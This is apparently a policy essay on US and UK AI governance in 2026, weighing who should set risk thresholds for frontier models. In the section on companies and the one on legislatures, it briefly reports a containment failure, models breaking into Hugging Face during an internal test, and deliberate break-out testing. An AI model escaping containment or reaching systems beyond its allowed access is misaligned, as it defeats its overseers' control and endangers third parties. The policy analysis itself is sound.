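The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, a cheaper model that could do the same damage would not be reviewed.

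OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 showed how the process worked before the framework was complete. For two weeks the company limited the model to approved organisations. De Mooy says roughly 100 had access in early August, and notes that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. It was also unclear when the 30-day review period began, what could justify extending it and what would happen when it ended. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperated because they thought resisting would hurt them more. After the June suspension, any company had reason to worry about what would happen if it declined a "voluntary" review.

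The Commerce Department already had a civilian body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give its parent institute, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. But the executive order gives NIST only a consulting role. Days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

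By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more influence and money.

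### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Forbes and NDTV Profit, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

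None of those measures sets a tolerable level of risk. As under the Illinois law, an auditor could check only whether a company followed its own controls.

Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science and technology advisers. Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies, which already lead the review of models, more influence over how the government treats the companies.

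### Proposals to change who decides

Several members of Congress want to replace these voluntary arrangements. They disagree about who should draw the line.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give that role to the Commerce Department. A new under secretary could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would give the secretary a clear power in place of the disputed one Lutnick used in June. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)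 reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

The American AI Security Act would make the NSA's review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day evaluation, with a possible 30-day extension, that covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

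Two Democratic senators favour NIST. Mark Warner proposed in July that NIST lead the testing and verification of models. He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, which MeriTalk summarises, would have NIST write standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, with continuous testing by the government and independent experts. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) adds that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms it meets the standards.

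Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a revised version of a 2023 bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, so judges would eventually have to decide how much risk is reasonable. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

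*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, goes furthest towards a common scale of danger. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. They would base both on the government's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards while staff were still building them.

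The older categories are easier to apply than hazard levels for AI would be. Inspectors can establish how much radioactive material a building holds or which virus a laboratory keeps, but they have to infer a model's abilities from tests, and an update can change those abilities overnight. Even so, if each level required particular safeguards, the whole industry would have to match safeguards to dangers, as Campos and colleagues do. Resident examiners would also learn of problems sooner than auditors who visit once a year, but the examiners might come to see risks the way the companies do.

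Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would draw the line | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
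| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department and NSA | Left to regulations and reviews |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Measurable standards, still to be written |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The government, and courts through the duty of care | "Unsafe", or a breach of the duty of care |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST with security, energy and health agencies | Hazard levels, still to be written |
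| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion of damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

Anthropic's figures resemble those in California's law, and both specify severity but not likelihood. The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" are too vague to specify a likelihood, as is "present" in NIST's advice on catastrophic risks. NIST's standards and the hazard levels could include a likelihood, but their supporters have not proposed one.

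### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has more money than its American counterpart but no more authority. It evaluates models that companies let it test, advises ministers and publishes some of its findings. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. According to the report, Britain has yet to define which AI risks are acceptable and lacks statutory powers to obtain access to models or to stop a dangerous one.

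Andy Burnham, the prime minister, still relies on companies' cooperation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. The institute is expected to publish proposals for international technical standards.

If the institute tests models but doesn't decide whether to block them, it can report that a model is dangerous without having to defend a decision to block it. But if it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, it has a reason to avoid offending them. A legal right to test models would remove much of that pressure without making the institute responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

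### What experts prefer

Schuett and colleagues asked who should set thresholds for advanced AI in a survey published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 to 2, and between 126 and 128 participants answered the question about who should set thresholds.

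| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement about companies alone scored lowest in the survey. The experts also worried that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). The highest-scoring statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system had crossed a threshold.

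The survey is good evidence that experts outside the companies distrust self-regulation, but weaker evidence about what should replace it. It treated "governments" as a single option, so it can't show whether the experts would prefer the NSA or NIST. The experts also answered in autumn 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. A panel is an easy answer to like because it includes everybody, but it still needs a rule for settling disagreements among its members. Schuett and colleagues add that the many questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds were desirable.

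### Companies and security agencies

Companies know their models best and can act fastest. After its containment failure in September, OpenAI halted training without needing anyone's permission. The company also has its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, a test that few outsiders have the access or computing power to run.

But a company that sets its own limit also makes money from what the limit allows. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause in urging senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Some developers partly agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. But even proposals for regulation can serve a company's interests. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Lutnick could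 not have suspended the company's models by letter without a judge's approval. This requirement is a reasonable protection against arbitrary decisions, but it would also make it harder to stop Anthropic in an emergency.

Security agencies can supply knowledge that the companies lack about who is likely to attack and how, and they can handle secret evidence. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

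The NSA's main weakness as a judge is that it may want to use the models it reviews. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they would value a model that excels at finding flaws. Semafor's commentary treats such use as the real purpose of the review, because early access gives the government a head start in both attack and defence. This conflict of interest could lead the agency to tolerate weak safeguards to avoid delaying a model it needs, or to exaggerate the danger to keep the model away from others.

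The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, so the proposal deals well with the developers' conflict of interest. It deals less well with the NSA's, because the centres already work for defence and security agencies and may hesitate to contradict them.

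### A civilian regulator

A civilian regulator would have less reason than a national security agency to want a dangerous capability for itself. It could publish its rules, take evidence from hospitals and power companies, and let developers appeal. It could also add up the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which is difficult if a different agency handles each hazard. The FAA and Britain's HSE already combine technical expertise with published limits.

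Rasser wants Congress to create an agency of this kind to review the security of AI models. It would have its own emergency powers and work towards recognising allied countries' reviews. He expects critics to object that the industry would capture the agency or politicians would control it. He replies that the government is already vulnerable to capture, because in June it acted on one company's unverified claim about another company's product.

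His reply is a strong argument against the current arrangements, but it doesn't show that a new agency would resist the same pressures. CAISI's experience suggests that a civilian body inside a government department has little protection from them. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A regulator would need secure funding, a legal duty to publish and a leader with a fixed term. It would also need staff who could follow the work of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and $10 million a year is unlikely to pay for such staff.

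### Legislatures and the public

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk to impose on people who can't refuse it, because voters can remove their representatives but not the NSA's director or OpenAI's board. Voters also appear to want action. In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

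It is hard to write technical rules that still work a year later. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, might not have applied even to a breach disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

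Congress may also be unable to pass a strong bill over Trump's opposition. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. From January the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so even if they all voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more success with measures that both parties already support, such as protecting models from theft.

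Legislators could leave writing the tests to a regulator and instruct it to propose a tolerable level of risk, consult the public and defend the figure before Congress. HSE's limits began similarly, when the head of a public inquiry asked for published guidelines. The regulator could then turn the limit into performance criteria, using the companies' evidence and security agencies' advice about likely attackers. Each body would contribute what it knows, and one public authority would be answerable for accepting the risk.

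### International agreement

National limits cannot fully protect a country from models built elsewhere. A pandemic would cross borders, and attackers could use a foreign model against American hospitals. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, argues in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that governments have a rational interest in an agreement, because each wants the others to follow some rules. He compares this with how states manage nuclear risks.

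That comparison is more encouraging about motives than about enforcement, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can establish what a secret model can do. Political support is also missing. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Burnham hopes countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. Until then, shared tests and recognition of allies' reviews seem more achievable than a common limit, and they would make countries' results easier to compare if governments later agreed on a limit.

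### What has to stay secret?

Some parts of a government review need to be secret. If the test questions became public, developers could train models on them and the results would no longer measure ability. Tests might also involve unpatched software flaws or reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers.

These reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy points out that US export controls have long combined secret assessments with published limits, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so a company could work out whether the rules applied to its product. For AI, the government could state that it reviews any model able to break into a typical company network without expert help, while keeping secret the practice networks it uses for testing.

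The comparison with encryption is inexact because anyone can check the length of an encryption key, while a model's measured hacking ability depends on the test and on how hard the testers try. A developer might therefore conclude that its model was exempt and then find that the NSA disagreed. Unclassified practice tests would reduce such surprises. De Mooy also suggests publishing a screen based on computing or capability, although extra training can make a model more dangerous while using little more computing.

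The case for secrecy is weakest for the tolerable level of risk. Publishing a limit on the annual chance of a major hospital shutdown reveals nothing about how to cause one. The Walske criteria for nuclear weapons are public, although the weapons' designs are not. Developers might aim to finish just below a published limit, but that is harmless if the limit is right and the tests are accurate. If the tests are poor, secrecy also hides their faults from people who could correct them. Semafor's commentary suggests that the government may have little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

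The government could also publish how long reviews last, what decisions are possible and who qualifies as a trusted partner. De Mooy wants it to give written reasons for each decision, allow appeals to another authority and report each year how many models it reviewed and with what results. Only specific technical findings would stay classified.

Her proposal to let developers release models when the review period expires is more questionable. A deadline stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely, and the American AI Security Act includes a similar rule. But an understaffed agency could run out of time on the models that are hardest to test. If a model might help cause a pandemic, an unfinished review should count as "not shown", and the developer should have to wait. Requiring the government to explain each extension to a judge or to the congressional intelligence committees, whose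 members can examine the classified evidence, could prevent abuse.
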